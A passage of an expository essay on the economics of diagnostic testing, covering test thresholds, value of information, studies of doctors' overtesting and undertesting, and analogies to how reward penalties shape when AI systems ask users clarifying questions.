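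When costs are included, the test isn't worth running for any of the four groups. In the rainy season, its value peaks at €0.44 for young children and €0.64 for older patients, both below its price. If only deaths are counted, older patients in the rainy season are the only group worth testing. With costs included, artemisinin drugs aren't worth giving them either, because the treatment threshold rises to 52.5 percent. But an older drug combination costs only €0.14, which lowers the threshold to 10.3 percent and makes treating all of these patients without testing the best policy.

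Some of these results are fragile. If only deaths are counted, a young child's chance of malaria in the dry season is just a tenth of a percentage point above the range where testing is worthwhile. If a death averted is valued at €525, the low end of the values that Bisoffi and colleagues considered, the artemisinin drugs aren't worth their price even for an adult who certainly has malaria. The calculation also leaves out drug resistance, although the testing rule was meant to stop health workers overusing the drugs. Still, the chance of malaria ranged from 1.7 to 63 percent across the four groups, so no single rule about testing is likely to suit all of them.

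### Whether more research is worth funding

The malaria thresholds depend on uncertain estimates, such as the death rate from treatment, and a new study could improve those estimates. Health economists use the value of information to decide whether such a study is worth paying for.

Analysts often start with the expected value of perfect information, which is what removing all the uncertainty would be worth. In the example with B = 9, a perfect test given at a 10 percent probability of disease would let the doctor treat exactly the patients who have it, for an average gain of 0.1 × 9, or 0.9. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that this value equals the expected loss from deciding wrongly on present evidence. A doctor who treats nobody at 10 percent is wrong one time in ten and loses 9 when wrong, for an average loss of 0.9.

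The value of perfect information is the most that any research could be worth. *Early cost-effectiveness of tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (TIL) for second line treatment* compared two treatments for advanced melanoma, one that uses the patient's own immune cells and the drug ipilimumab. The value of perfect information was almost €3 million, so it would not be worth spending more than that on further trials to settle which treatment was more cost-effective.

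Real studies leave some uncertainty, so the expected value of sample information measures what a particular data set, such as a trial with 200 patients, would be worth. The expected value of partial perfect information, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls it, is the value of learning one unknown perfectly, and it shows where research would help most. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* applied the sample version to a proposed trial of a bladder test. It subtracted the costs of running the trial and of delaying recommendations in the meantime from the value of the trial's data, then looked for the number of patients that gave the largest net gain.

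A question to a user is a very small study, so the value of perfect information also limits what it can be worth. If that value is less than the cost of the least costly question available, a system can commit to an answer without evaluating any questions.

### How the error penalty changes a question's worth

The reward specification, particularly the error penalty λ, determines what a test is worth to an AI system, as B and H do for a doctor.

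Suppose a system's best answer is 70 percent likely to be right, and it can ask one question. The reply has a two-in-three chance of raising that figure to 95 percent and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 20 percent. No other answer is ever more than 20 percent likely to be right.

With no error penalty, answering immediately earns 0.7 on average. If the system asks first, it will give the same answer whatever the reply, because even a 20 percent chance of a point is better than nothing. It then earns 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20, which is also 0.7. The question therefore adds nothing to the expected score, although it would separate a nearly certain answer from one that is probably wrong. If points are deducted for asking, the question lowers the expected score.

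If λ = 4 and the system can abstain for zero points, answering immediately would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, so without the question the system should abstain. If it asks and its confidence rises to 95 percent, answering earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75. If its confidence drops to 20 percent, it abstains. The chance of reaching 95 percent is 2/3, so the question is worth 2/3 × 0.75, or 0.5.

| Penalty (λ) | Confidence needed to answer | Best score without asking | Best score after asking | Worth of the question |
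|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2.33 | 70% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question is most valuable at λ = 2.33, where the confidence needed to answer equals the 70 percent the system already has. Its value then falls as λ rises, reaching zero at λ = 19, because no reply can raise the system's confidence above 95 percent. A very severe penalty can therefore discourage questions as well as answers. At λ = 100, Mohamadi and colleagues' example for medical diagnosis, this question would be useless unless the system could ask more questions after it.

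The value in the top row is zero only because there is no good rival answer. If the unfavourable reply made some other answer 80 percent likely, the system could switch to it, and the question would be worth 0.2 even without a penalty. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards a question that leads to a better answer, but gives no credit for showing that the current answer is unsafe. Doctors often ask questions to find out whether a diagnosis is shaky, because they can refer the patient if it is.

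### Why information gain can pick the wrong test

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation, whether or not the observation changes any decision. Information gain is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It is convenient because it requires no estimate of B, H or λ, but this is also a weakness because the choice of question then ignores those quantities.

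In the running example, the test yields about 0.40 bits for a patient with a 50 percent chance of the disease. But a negative result leaves an 11 percent chance, which is still above the 10 percent treatment threshold, so the doctor would treat the patient either way and the test is worth nothing. A different test misses only 1 percent of people with the disease but clears only 40 percent of those without it. It yields about 0.21 bits, but a negative result leaves a 2.4 percent chance of disease, so the doctor can safely withhold treatment, and the test is worth 0.155. If both tests cost 0.1, ranking them by information gain selects the useless one. A training bonus for information gain has the same defect.

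*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a system of this kind, called ACTMED. A language model estimates the patient's probability of disease, generates several plausible results for each available test, and estimates the probability again given each result. ACTMED then recommends the test with the largest expected shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A clinician can accept or overrule the recommendation.

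Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that choosing tests by KL divergence works better than measuring the fall in uncertainty directly, because the direct measure can favour a test that leaves a confident but wrong belief unchanged. With GPT-4o, KL divergence gave 83.9 percent accuracy on hepatitis C against 77.0 percent for the direct measure, though the gap was under one percentage point on diabetes and kidney disease. In theory, the two measures should have the same expected value, because Bayes' theorem requires the probabilities after a test to average out to the probability before it. The gap presumably arises because a language model's estimated probabilities don't always do so.

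ACTMED was good at finding informative tests. With a limit of three tests per patient, it was more accurate on hepatitis and diabetes than the model was when choosing tests by its own reasoning. At the strictest of three stopping settings, GPT-4o ordered an average of 2.3 tests for hepatitis, 1.7 for diabetes and 1.0 for kidney disease. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged about 94.5 percent of its choices reasonable. But the experiments do not show whether the tests were worth ordering. The stopping rule measures confidence relative to a 50 percent threshold, which suits a disease only if missing it and treating it needlessly do equal harm. The experiments also gave every test the same cost, because realistic costs would have needed expert clinical input.

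### Tests that pay only together

So far we have judged each test on its own. This can be a mistake when a test is useful mainly because of what it allows next.

The earlier test has sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8 and cost 0.1. For a patient with a 3 percent chance of disease, it is worth 8.3 × 0.03 − 0.2, or 0.049, which is less than it costs, so a doctor who looks only one step ahead will not order it. Now suppose a second test is available with the same accuracy and cost, and its errors are independent of the first's. Evaluating the two tests together means working backward from the end.

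About 22 percent of such patients will test positive on the first test, and their chance of disease is then 12.2 percent. Treating them is worth 0.22 and running the second test is worth 0.71, so the doctor should run the second test. The other 78 percent test negative, with a chance of disease around 0.4 percent, and need nothing more. The whole plan is worth 0.22 × 0.71 minus the 0.1 for the first test, or about 0.06, so the two tests are worth ordering in sequence for this patient even though neither is worth ordering alone.

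This method is called backward induction. It finds the best choice and its value in every situation that could arise at the last step, then uses those values to choose at the step before, and so on back to the start. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman made it the basis of dynamic programming. Its drawback is the number of situations it has to evaluate. With ten yes/no questions and time to ask five of them, there are almost a million possible sequences of questions and replies.

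The order of tests matters too. Böttcher and Felder show that if the doctor will treat only patients who test positive on both tests, reversing the order can change the cost but not the value of the information. It is better to start with a test that is cheap or often negative, because a negative result makes the other test unnecessary. In their prostate cancer example, ultrasound with a rectal probe comes last whenever all three available tests are used. They also assume that the tests' errors are independent, but acknowledge that real test results may be correlated.

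A much simpler method works when each new piece of evidence bears on the same yes/no question. Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, updates the odds after each result and stops when they pass an upper or a lower limit. Each positive result in the example multiplies the odds of disease by 4.5, and each negative result divides them by 8. Suppose the odds start even and the doctor wants to be 95 percent sure, which means odds of 19 to 1 in either direction. The doctor can stop after two positives, which give odds of about 20 to 1, or after two negatives, which give 64 to 1 against. One of each leaves the question open. Wald showed that this rule is the best possible for deciding between two precise hypotheses using one source of evidence.

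The exact problem becomes hard again when there are several sources. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that can put a yes/no question to many language models, which differ in price, speed and accuracy. They proved that the best policy may have to use every model, and that finding it would take an impractical amount of dynamic programming. But when the required confidence is very high, a policy that uses only two models comes close to the lowest possible cost. It queries one model while the evidence favours yes and the other while the evidence favours no. They also proved that, when each reply carries little evidence, the best plan with a fixed number of queries costs four times as much as the best plan that can stop early.

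These results assume that each reply is independent evidence, even when the replies come from the same model. That seems doubtful for language models, because a model that misinterprets a question once will probably do so again. Li and colleagues' stopping rule also requires the same confidence for yes as for no, which is unsuitable for triage.

### A language model that calculates what its questions are worth

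*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for language models to do this calculation while talking to a user, with no extra training. The model first assigns probabilities to the possible truths, such as a list of diseases, and the program works out how much the best immediate answer is worth. The model then proposes a few questions with a limited set of replies, and predicts how likely each reply is and how it would change the probabilities. For each question, the program averages the value of the best answer over the possible replies, then subtracts the value of answering now and the cost of the question. If the result is above zero for any question, the model asks the one with the highest result and repeats the process. Otherwise it gives the best answer it has.

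In one task, a version of Twenty Questions, the model had to identify either one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points. In another, it saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict the user's choice among three new ones. The last task used an online shop, and Dong and colleagues removed details from the user's request, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

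They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide without a set rule, and asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings of the fixed number and the threshold and reported the best. The table gives the results for Twenty Questions. The scores work out as totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 before costs.

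| Model | Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (20 questions for animals, 10 for diseases) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (always 10 questions) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always 5 questions) |
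| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The value-of-information method did clearly better than confidence thresholds for GPT-4.1, whose best threshold scored 11.49 at the lower cost and 7.84 at the higher one. It also needed no tuning, whereas the best alternative changed nearly every time the cost did. Dong and colleagues give examples of how a fixed threshold fails. In one medical case, a system with a 90 percent threshold would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information method continued to the thirteenth question and settled on constipation. In an animal game, the value-of-information method correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions at 55 percent confidence, while the threshold method took seventeen questions to earn the same single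 point.

Gains on the other tasks were smaller. On the flight task at the lower cost, GPT-4.1 scored 0.35, against 0.32 for the best fixed number of questions. On the shopping task at the higher cost, it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 it would have scored by never asking.

A correct calculation should never do worse on average than not asking, since it leads to a question only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The losses at high costs therefore suggest that the models overestimated how much their questions would help. A printed example from the animal game supports this. A yes/no question can at most double the chance that the best guess is right, so at the example's stated confidence of 5 percent, one question can be worth no more than 0.05. The example lists a value of 0.26. With accurate probabilities, the method would hardly have started the game, because it looks only one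 step ahead and a first question about 100 equally likely animals is worth at most 0.01. The models' overestimates may have compensated for this limitation when questions cost little, then lost them points when questions cost more. GPT-4.1 also asked almost as many questions when the cost rose fivefold, with the average falling only from 11.8 to 11.5 in the animal games and from 8.1 to 8.0 in the medical cases.

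The scoring is too simple for medicine because a wrong diagnosis loses no points. A question that would only reveal that the leading diagnosis is unsafe is therefore worth nothing, as in the example with λ = 0. Raising the reward from 1 to 10 doesn't change that. It has the same effect on the decision to ask as cutting the penalty for asking a question to a tenth. The algorithm could handle a penalty for dangerous errors and an option to refer the patient, because it accepts any list of final actions, with any values assigned to them. It would still depend on the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

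## How wrong probabilities made doctors test too much and too little

Doctors have the same difficulty with their own estimates. The threshold model shows what to do at a given probability of disease, but doctors' estimates of that probability are often far off. Even a doctor with perfectly chosen thresholds will test the wrong patients if the probabilities are wrong.

### What practitioners believe about common cases

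Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. Each respondent read four short cases and estimated how likely the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians used published research to work out a range for each probability. The table gives the respondents' median estimates, with the panel's ranges in brackets.

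| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

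Every median estimate was too high. The heart case described a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, no risk factors and a normal electrocardiogram (ECG). After a positive stress test, respondents gave her a 70 percent chance of cardiac ischaemia, or poor blood flow to the heart muscle. Based on the evidence, her chance was at most 11 percent, yet 78 percent of respondents would have treated her for ischaemia.

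Some of the errors came from respondents' estimates before the test, and some from how they revised those estimates after the result. Morgan and colleagues compared the estimates before and after each result to find the factor by which respondents had multiplied the odds of disease. For a positive urine culture, the median factor was 9, which the evidence supports. The final estimate was wrong mainly because respondents had started at 20 percent instead of 1 percent or less. For a positive stress test, the factor was 21, when it should have been between 2 and 2.7.

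Respondents also gave wrong answers when the question supplied all the numbers. It described a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. A positive result means only a 2 percent chance of disease, but the median answer was 95 percent.

Overestimating the probability of a disease can make a test pointless. Nearly all respondents would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia after a positive X-ray, and 72.5 percent would also do so after a negative one. For most of them, the X-ray could not change the prescription, so it had no value for that decision. They overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but prescribing was reasonable given that estimate, since a patient with an even chance of pneumonia probably should get antibiotics.

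A survey can't show how doctors treat real patients. More than half of the respondents were still in residency training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker. They had no calculators or reference works, and they had to state a probability before interpreting a result, which they may never do at work. One respondent said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine." If so, doctors might make better decisions than you would expect from their estimates.

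### Whom one hospital tested

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes in 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9 percent of visits, using either a stress test or catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. About 15 percent of these tests led to a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer count as a positive result.

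They trained a machine-learning model on three-quarters of the patients to predict who would test positive, using only what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. Among the tested patients in the remaining quarter, the share with positive results rose from 1 percent in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55 percent in the tenth with the highest.

On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life gained, which looked worthwhile against a common limit of $150,000. But 62 percent of the tests cost more than that limit per life-year, and tests on the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients cost $1.35 million per life-year. Tests on the highest-risk fifth cost $46,017 per life-year, yet doctors tested only 38 percent of the patients whose predicted risk was that high.

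Some of the waste came from doctors preferring the wrong test, which better probabilities would not fix. In an appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) report that stress tests were not cost-effective for any risk group, while catheterization was cost-effective for the three-fifths of patients at highest risk.

### What the doctors might have known

Undertesting is harder to show than overtesting, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. The doctors may also have had good reasons not to test. Baicker and Obermeyer, in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, give the example of a high-risk patient with a bruise on the chest that explains the pain but that the algorithm can't see.

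The doctors clearly knew things that the algorithm did not. If its predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors found in the held-out group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECG recordings to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

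They therefore used the algorithm only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors' decisions by what then happened to those patients. For the untested, they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage within 30 days. Clinical guidelines support testing when the chance of such an event is above 2 percent. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1 percent, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But just under 1 percent of the untested had a predicted risk that matched the top fifth of tested patients, and their rate was 8.3 percent. If doctors had skipped these tests because they could see that the patients were safe, the rate should have been low.

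Doctors seem to have missed the danger in at least some of these patients, rather than judging them too frail for an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had excluded people aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis. They also reasoned that a doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG even for a frail patient, since it is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs, so the lack of one suggests that the doctor did not suspect a heart attack. In the highest-risk quarter, untested patients who had not even had an ECG still had an event rate of 4.3 percent.

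The most direct evidence comes from a natural experiment. Staff on some triage shifts sent more patients for testing than staff on others, so a patient's chance of a test depended partly on when they arrived. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts while adjusting for the hour, the day, the time of year and the patient's predicted risk. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better over the following year. But among the highest-risk fifth, mortality over that year was 2.6 percentage points (about a third) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

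The direction of that result is easier to believe than its size. Doctors tested 32.3 percent of the highest-risk patients on the highest-testing quarter of shifts and 5.8 percent on the lowest-testing quarter. Even if 43 percent of the extra tests led to treatment, as in the highest-risk fifth of tested patients, only about 11 more patients in 100 were treated. To account for the result, treatment would have had to save nearly one in four of them from dying within a year. In their cost calculations, Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment cuts the losses by a quarter, which implies that it would save about one in 20.

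Chance may have inflated the estimate, which has a standard error nearly half its size. Staff on high-testing shifts may also have cared for heart patients better in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would also have helped low-risk patients, who did no better on those shifts, but this doesn't rule out better care for heart patients in particular. The experiment also provides no evidence about patients who wouldn't have been tested on any shift.

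The results seem to extend beyond one hospital. In 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, 53 percent of tests were not worth their cost at $150,000 per life-year. Tests that should have been done but weren't amounted to at least 18 percent of the number performed. But these insurance records contain no ECGs or blood results, so it is harder to rule out that doctors had good reasons for leaving a patient untested.

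### Wrong prices and wrong probabilities

Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe the problem with a testing rule that has only one threshold, because a cardiologist can place a stent only after finding the blockage, and treating without a test is not an option. Their ideal rule is to test when the true probability of a blockage is above Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold. A real doctor has only an estimate of the probability, h, and may also gain something personally from testing, such as a fee. That private benefit, ν (the Greek letter nu), offsets part of the test's cost, c. With Se and Sp again standing for sensitivity and specificity, the doctor tests when

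h > [(1 − Sp)H + c − ν] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

The private benefit lowers the threshold for every patient, while a misjudged probability changes which patients seem to be above the threshold without moving it.

A private benefit from testing lowers the risk threshold at which a doctor orders a test. If the doctor's probabilities are correct, this can cause only overtesting, because every patient above the ideal threshold is also above the lowered one. Similarly, a personal burden from testing raises the threshold and can cause only undertesting. So when one doctor both tests low-risk patients and fails to test high-risk ones, the doctor's probabilities must be wrong. The inference is weaker for a whole hospital, where eager doctors could overtest and reluctant ones undertest even if all of them had accurate probabilities.

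Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found other evidence that doctors misjudge risk. The model that best predicted whom doctors tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224, which suggests that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. Patients who came in with it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

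### Why a higher price cuts useful tests too

In the running example, where B is 9 and H is 1, the test costs 0.1 and is worth running when the chance of disease is between 3.6 and 41.2 percent. Suppose that Carla has a 2 percent chance of disease but her doctor believes it is 10 percent, and that David has a 10 percent chance but the doctor believes it is 2 percent. The doctor tests Carla, which loses 0.13 on average, and sends David home without a test worth 0.53.

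Now suppose an insurer charges the doctor for each test or pays a bonus for it. The table shows the average value to patients, excluding the charge or bonus.

| What changes | Carla (2%, believed 10%) | David (10%, believed 2%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tested: −0.13 | Not tested: 0 | −0.13 |
| Charge of 0.3 | Tested: −0.13 | Not tested: 0 | −0.13 |
| Charge of 0.6 | Not tested: 0 | Not tested: 0 | 0 |
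| Bonus of 0.2 | Tested: −0.13 | Tested, result ignored: −0.10 | −0.23 |
| The doctor learns the true probabilities | Not tested: 0 | Tested: 0.53 | 0.53 |

The doctor thinks Carla is exactly at the treatment threshold, where a test is worth most. Any charge large enough to stop her test therefore stops every test, including those for patients whom the doctor correctly puts at 10 percent, each of whom loses 0.53. If the doctor instead put Carla's chance at 15 percent, a charge of 0.6 would make treating her without a test seem better than testing her. Since her true risk is 2 percent, treating her without a test would lose 0.80, six times as much as the wasted test.

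The bonus gets David tested, but a doctor who starts from a 2 percent chance of disease will take a positive result to mean 8.4 percent. That is below the treatment threshold of 10 percent, so the doctor doesn't treat him, although his true chance is now 33 percent. A hospital could require treatment after every positive result, which would make David's test worth 0.53 again, but the bonus would still reward testing Carla.

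The hospital data fit this pattern. Low-testing shifts avoided waste, testing 0.4 percent of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0 percent on high-testing shifts. But they also tested only 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3 percent on high-testing shifts. Chance explains part of these gaps, because an average shift saw 62 patients and tested only about two. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same pattern when they compared regions in the Medicare data, where the numbers are far larger. Neither comparison involves a change in price, so they show how doctors who test less choose their patients but only suggest how doctors would respond to a charge.

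Baicker and Obermeyer conclude that raising or lowering payments will probably reduce either overtesting or undertesting and worsen the other. They estimate that the best policy would cut 62 percent of current tests and add tests for patients who now go untested, with the additions equal to 16 percent of the current number.

### Evidence from other tests and other doctors

An earlier study of a different disease also found that choosing the wrong patients did more harm than testing too many. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, examined 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients and the use of CT scans to look for pulmonary embolism, usually a blood clot in the lung. They estimated that 84 percent of doctors overtested, meaning that the scans they were least sure about cost more than they were worth. Ending this would halve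 the number of scans and raise their total net benefit by 60 percent. Giving the known risk factors their proper weight would raise it by more than 300 percent, mostly by finding more clots. Doctors received no direct payment for ordering the scans, so fees probably don't explain the overuse.

The 300 percent figure depends on estimating the risk of patients who never had a scan. Mullainathan and Obermeyer object that it assumes the records capture what the doctor knew, and their own ECG check shows how misleading that assumption can be. Abaluck and colleagues also assume that a negative scan has no value. That is reasonable for this test but would not be for one that often rules out a dangerous treatment.

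Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's 2022 study of radiologists offers a different explanation for some apparent overuse. Baicker and Obermeyer cite it as showing that differences in diagnostic skill can cause both overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis of pneumonia. In its model, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer explain, radiologists know that their readings are unreliable and compensate, for instance by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases. A less skilled doctor who tests more may therefore be acting sensibly on weak information. Charging that doctor more for tests would lead to more missed cases, while better training would reduce both kinds of error.

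In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2016) found a similar effect of skill in childbirth, where better decision-making by doctors meant fewer caesarean sections for low-risk mothers and more for high-risk ones. Chandra, Colla and Skinner attribute up to a quarter of the variation in productivity among hospitals to misallocation, and conclude that how hospitals spend money matters more than how much they spend.

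A correct probability helps only if the decision depends on it, and trials that gave doctors better probabilities have been disappointing. ReachMD describes the MARS-ED trial at a Dutch hospital, in which emergency doctors saw a machine-learning risk score after making a preliminary plan. The score predicted patients' outcomes well, but it changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. Medical Xpress' *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (2024) reports on a trial in which AI support led doctors to follow the evidence more closely without improving patients' cardiovascular outcomes. Moon's language models, which ignored the probabilities in their prompts, behaved much like the MARS-ED doctors.

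### What a price of inquiry can do for an AI system

Changing the penalty for inquiry in an AI reward moves the threshold for asking a question, as c and ν move the threshold for testing. This can make a system ask more or less often, but it can't direct the questions to the right cases if the system's confidence is wrong.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. The system can also ask one question that always reveals the right answer, but asking places a burden on the user equivalent to 0.5 points. The system is 95 percent confident on one group of cases but right only 60 percent of the time, and 60 percent confident on a second group but right 95 percent of the time. If the reward deducts 0.5 points for the question, the system answers the first group immediately, averaging −1.0 points, and asks about the second group, which it could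 safely have answered. Raising the deduction above 1 point stops the unnecessary questions, but the system then abstains on the second group, which it would usually have got right, and still answers the first.

Lowering the penalty for asking to 0.2 works better. The system then asks in both groups, and each case is worth 0.5 after subtracting the question's true burden on the user, which is also 0.5. With accurate confidence and the full penalty, it would ask only about the cases where it is right 60 percent of the time and answer the others, which would be worth 0.75 on average. A developer who can't fix a system's overconfidence may therefore be right to set the penalty below the true burden when errors do serious harm, but users will then face unnecessary questions. The lower penalty also helps only if the system uses the replies, and the doctor in the example failed to use the result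 of David's test.

The same distinction matters when a model seems to order too many tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that the tests and referrals recommended by language models for 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. That ratio alone can't show whether raising the penalty for ordering tests would help, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer's method could. A developer would sort the cases by an independent estimate of risk, then check how often the tests found anything and how often patients came to harm when the model had recommended no test. A higher penalty may be enough if the model wastes tests on low-risk patients but misses few high-risk ones, but it will probably lead to more missed cases if the model also misses many high-risk patients.

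Reinforcement learning has an advantage over charging doctors for tests because it can score the outcome as well as the test. A system that skips a useful question loses points when its answer is wrong, and training may gradually teach it which cases need a question. But this works only if the mistake lowers the score. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn of bias whenever an algorithm learns from data that human decisions produced. If a developer treats the diagnoses in hospital records as correct, a patient whose heart attack the doctors missed may be recorded as having a strained muscle. The system then earns full marks for repeating the doctors' mistake, and its probabilities can match the records perfectly while being wrong about the disease.

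## What the threshold model left out of the cost of testing

The threshold formula requires the costs and benefits of testing as well as accurate probabilities. The figures analysts enter for these costs and benefits can be far from what patients experience and from what influences doctors' decisions.

In the running example (B = 9, H = 1), the test costs 0.1. A doctor could easily arrive at such a figure by counting only the price, the discomfort and the wait, and forgetting any further care that the result leads to. Suppose the full cost is 0.5. Testing first is then worth 8.3p − 0.7, and it is the best choice only when the probability of disease is between 8.4 and 17.6 percent, rather than between 3.6 and 41.2 percent. A doctor who still assumes a cost of 0.1 will test a patient with a 5 percent chance of disease, expecting a gain of 0.12, but the patient will lose 0.29 on average. The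 doctor will also test a patient with a 30 percent chance, who would be 0.21 better off on average with immediate treatment.

An understated cost has a simple remedy, unlike a misjudged probability. Charging the doctor the missing 0.4 would correct all of these decisions, but it is hard to find out how much is missing.

### The care that follows one electrocardiogram

Some doctors order an ECG before cataract surgery, although the operation carries little risk and routine testing doesn't make it safer. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) used Medicare records to find out what these ECGs lead to. Of 110,183 patients without known heart disease, 11 percent had an ECG, which cost $50 to $55. Over the next 90 days, these patients had 5 to 11 more heart-related events per 100 people than patients who had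 no ECG. Most of the extra events were further tests, and the rest were mainly visits to cardiologists and new diagnoses. The extra care cost up to $565 per patient, about ten times the price of the ECG.

The $565 is probably too high. It is based on the upper estimate of 11 events per 100 patients, so it implies a cost of over $5,000 per event, which is a lot for what were mostly tests. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher in the ECG group, and heart care accounts for only a third of that. The two groups probably differed in ways that the analysis did not adjust for, such as the number of cardiologists nearby. A later study of ECGs at annual check-ups, by Ganguli and others, found a similar number of extra events, 6.1 per 100 patients, but an added cost of only $9.62 per patient, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Medical Overuse Is Not Just An Economic Problem* (2021). Thyroid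 tests at the same check-ups led to no measurable extra care. Multiplying every list price by ten is therefore not a reliable way to set a price for tests.

Many of these chains of care begin with an incidental finding, a result that needs follow-up but is unrelated to the reason for the test. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American internists about such cases in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. Sixty-eight percent said the follow-up had caused their patients psychological harm, 58 percent financial harm and 16 percent physical harm. A third said the test that led to their most recent case may not have been appropriate.

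But 91 percent of the internists had also seen follow-up uncover something important that they could act on, such as a cancer or a chronic disease. More of them saw fruitless follow-up at least monthly (31 percent) than useful follow-up (15 percent). The cost of a test should therefore include the average result of whatever follows, counting both gains and losses. A survey of doctors' memories can't supply that average, and fewer than half of the eligible doctors replied.

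### When a better test finds harmless disease

CT pulmonary angiography, a scan that shows clots in the arteries of the lungs, came into use in the United States in 1998. Doctors expected it to save lives by finding clots that older tests missed. *Time Trends in Pulmonary Embolism in the United States* (Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) compared national figures from before and after the scan was introduced.

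| Per 100,000 US adults | 1998 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital diagnoses of pulmonary embolism | 62.1 | 112.3 | +81% |
| Deaths to which it contributed | 12.3 | 11.9 | −3% |
| Presumed complications of blood thinners | 3.1 | 5.3 | +71% |

Deaths fell more slowly after the scan was introduced than in the five years before, when they dropped by 8 percent. If the extra diagnoses had been dangerous clots, treating them should have cut deaths sharply. The share of diagnosed patients who died in hospital did fall, from 12.1 to 7.8 percent, but that happens whenever doctors add harmless cases to the total. Wiener and colleagues conclude that many of the new cases were overdiagnosis, the detection of an abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death.

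They calculate that even if the scan caused the whole fall in deaths, doctors diagnosed 128 extra patients for each death avoided. The figures in the table also work out to five or six extra complications, mostly bleeding, per death avoided.

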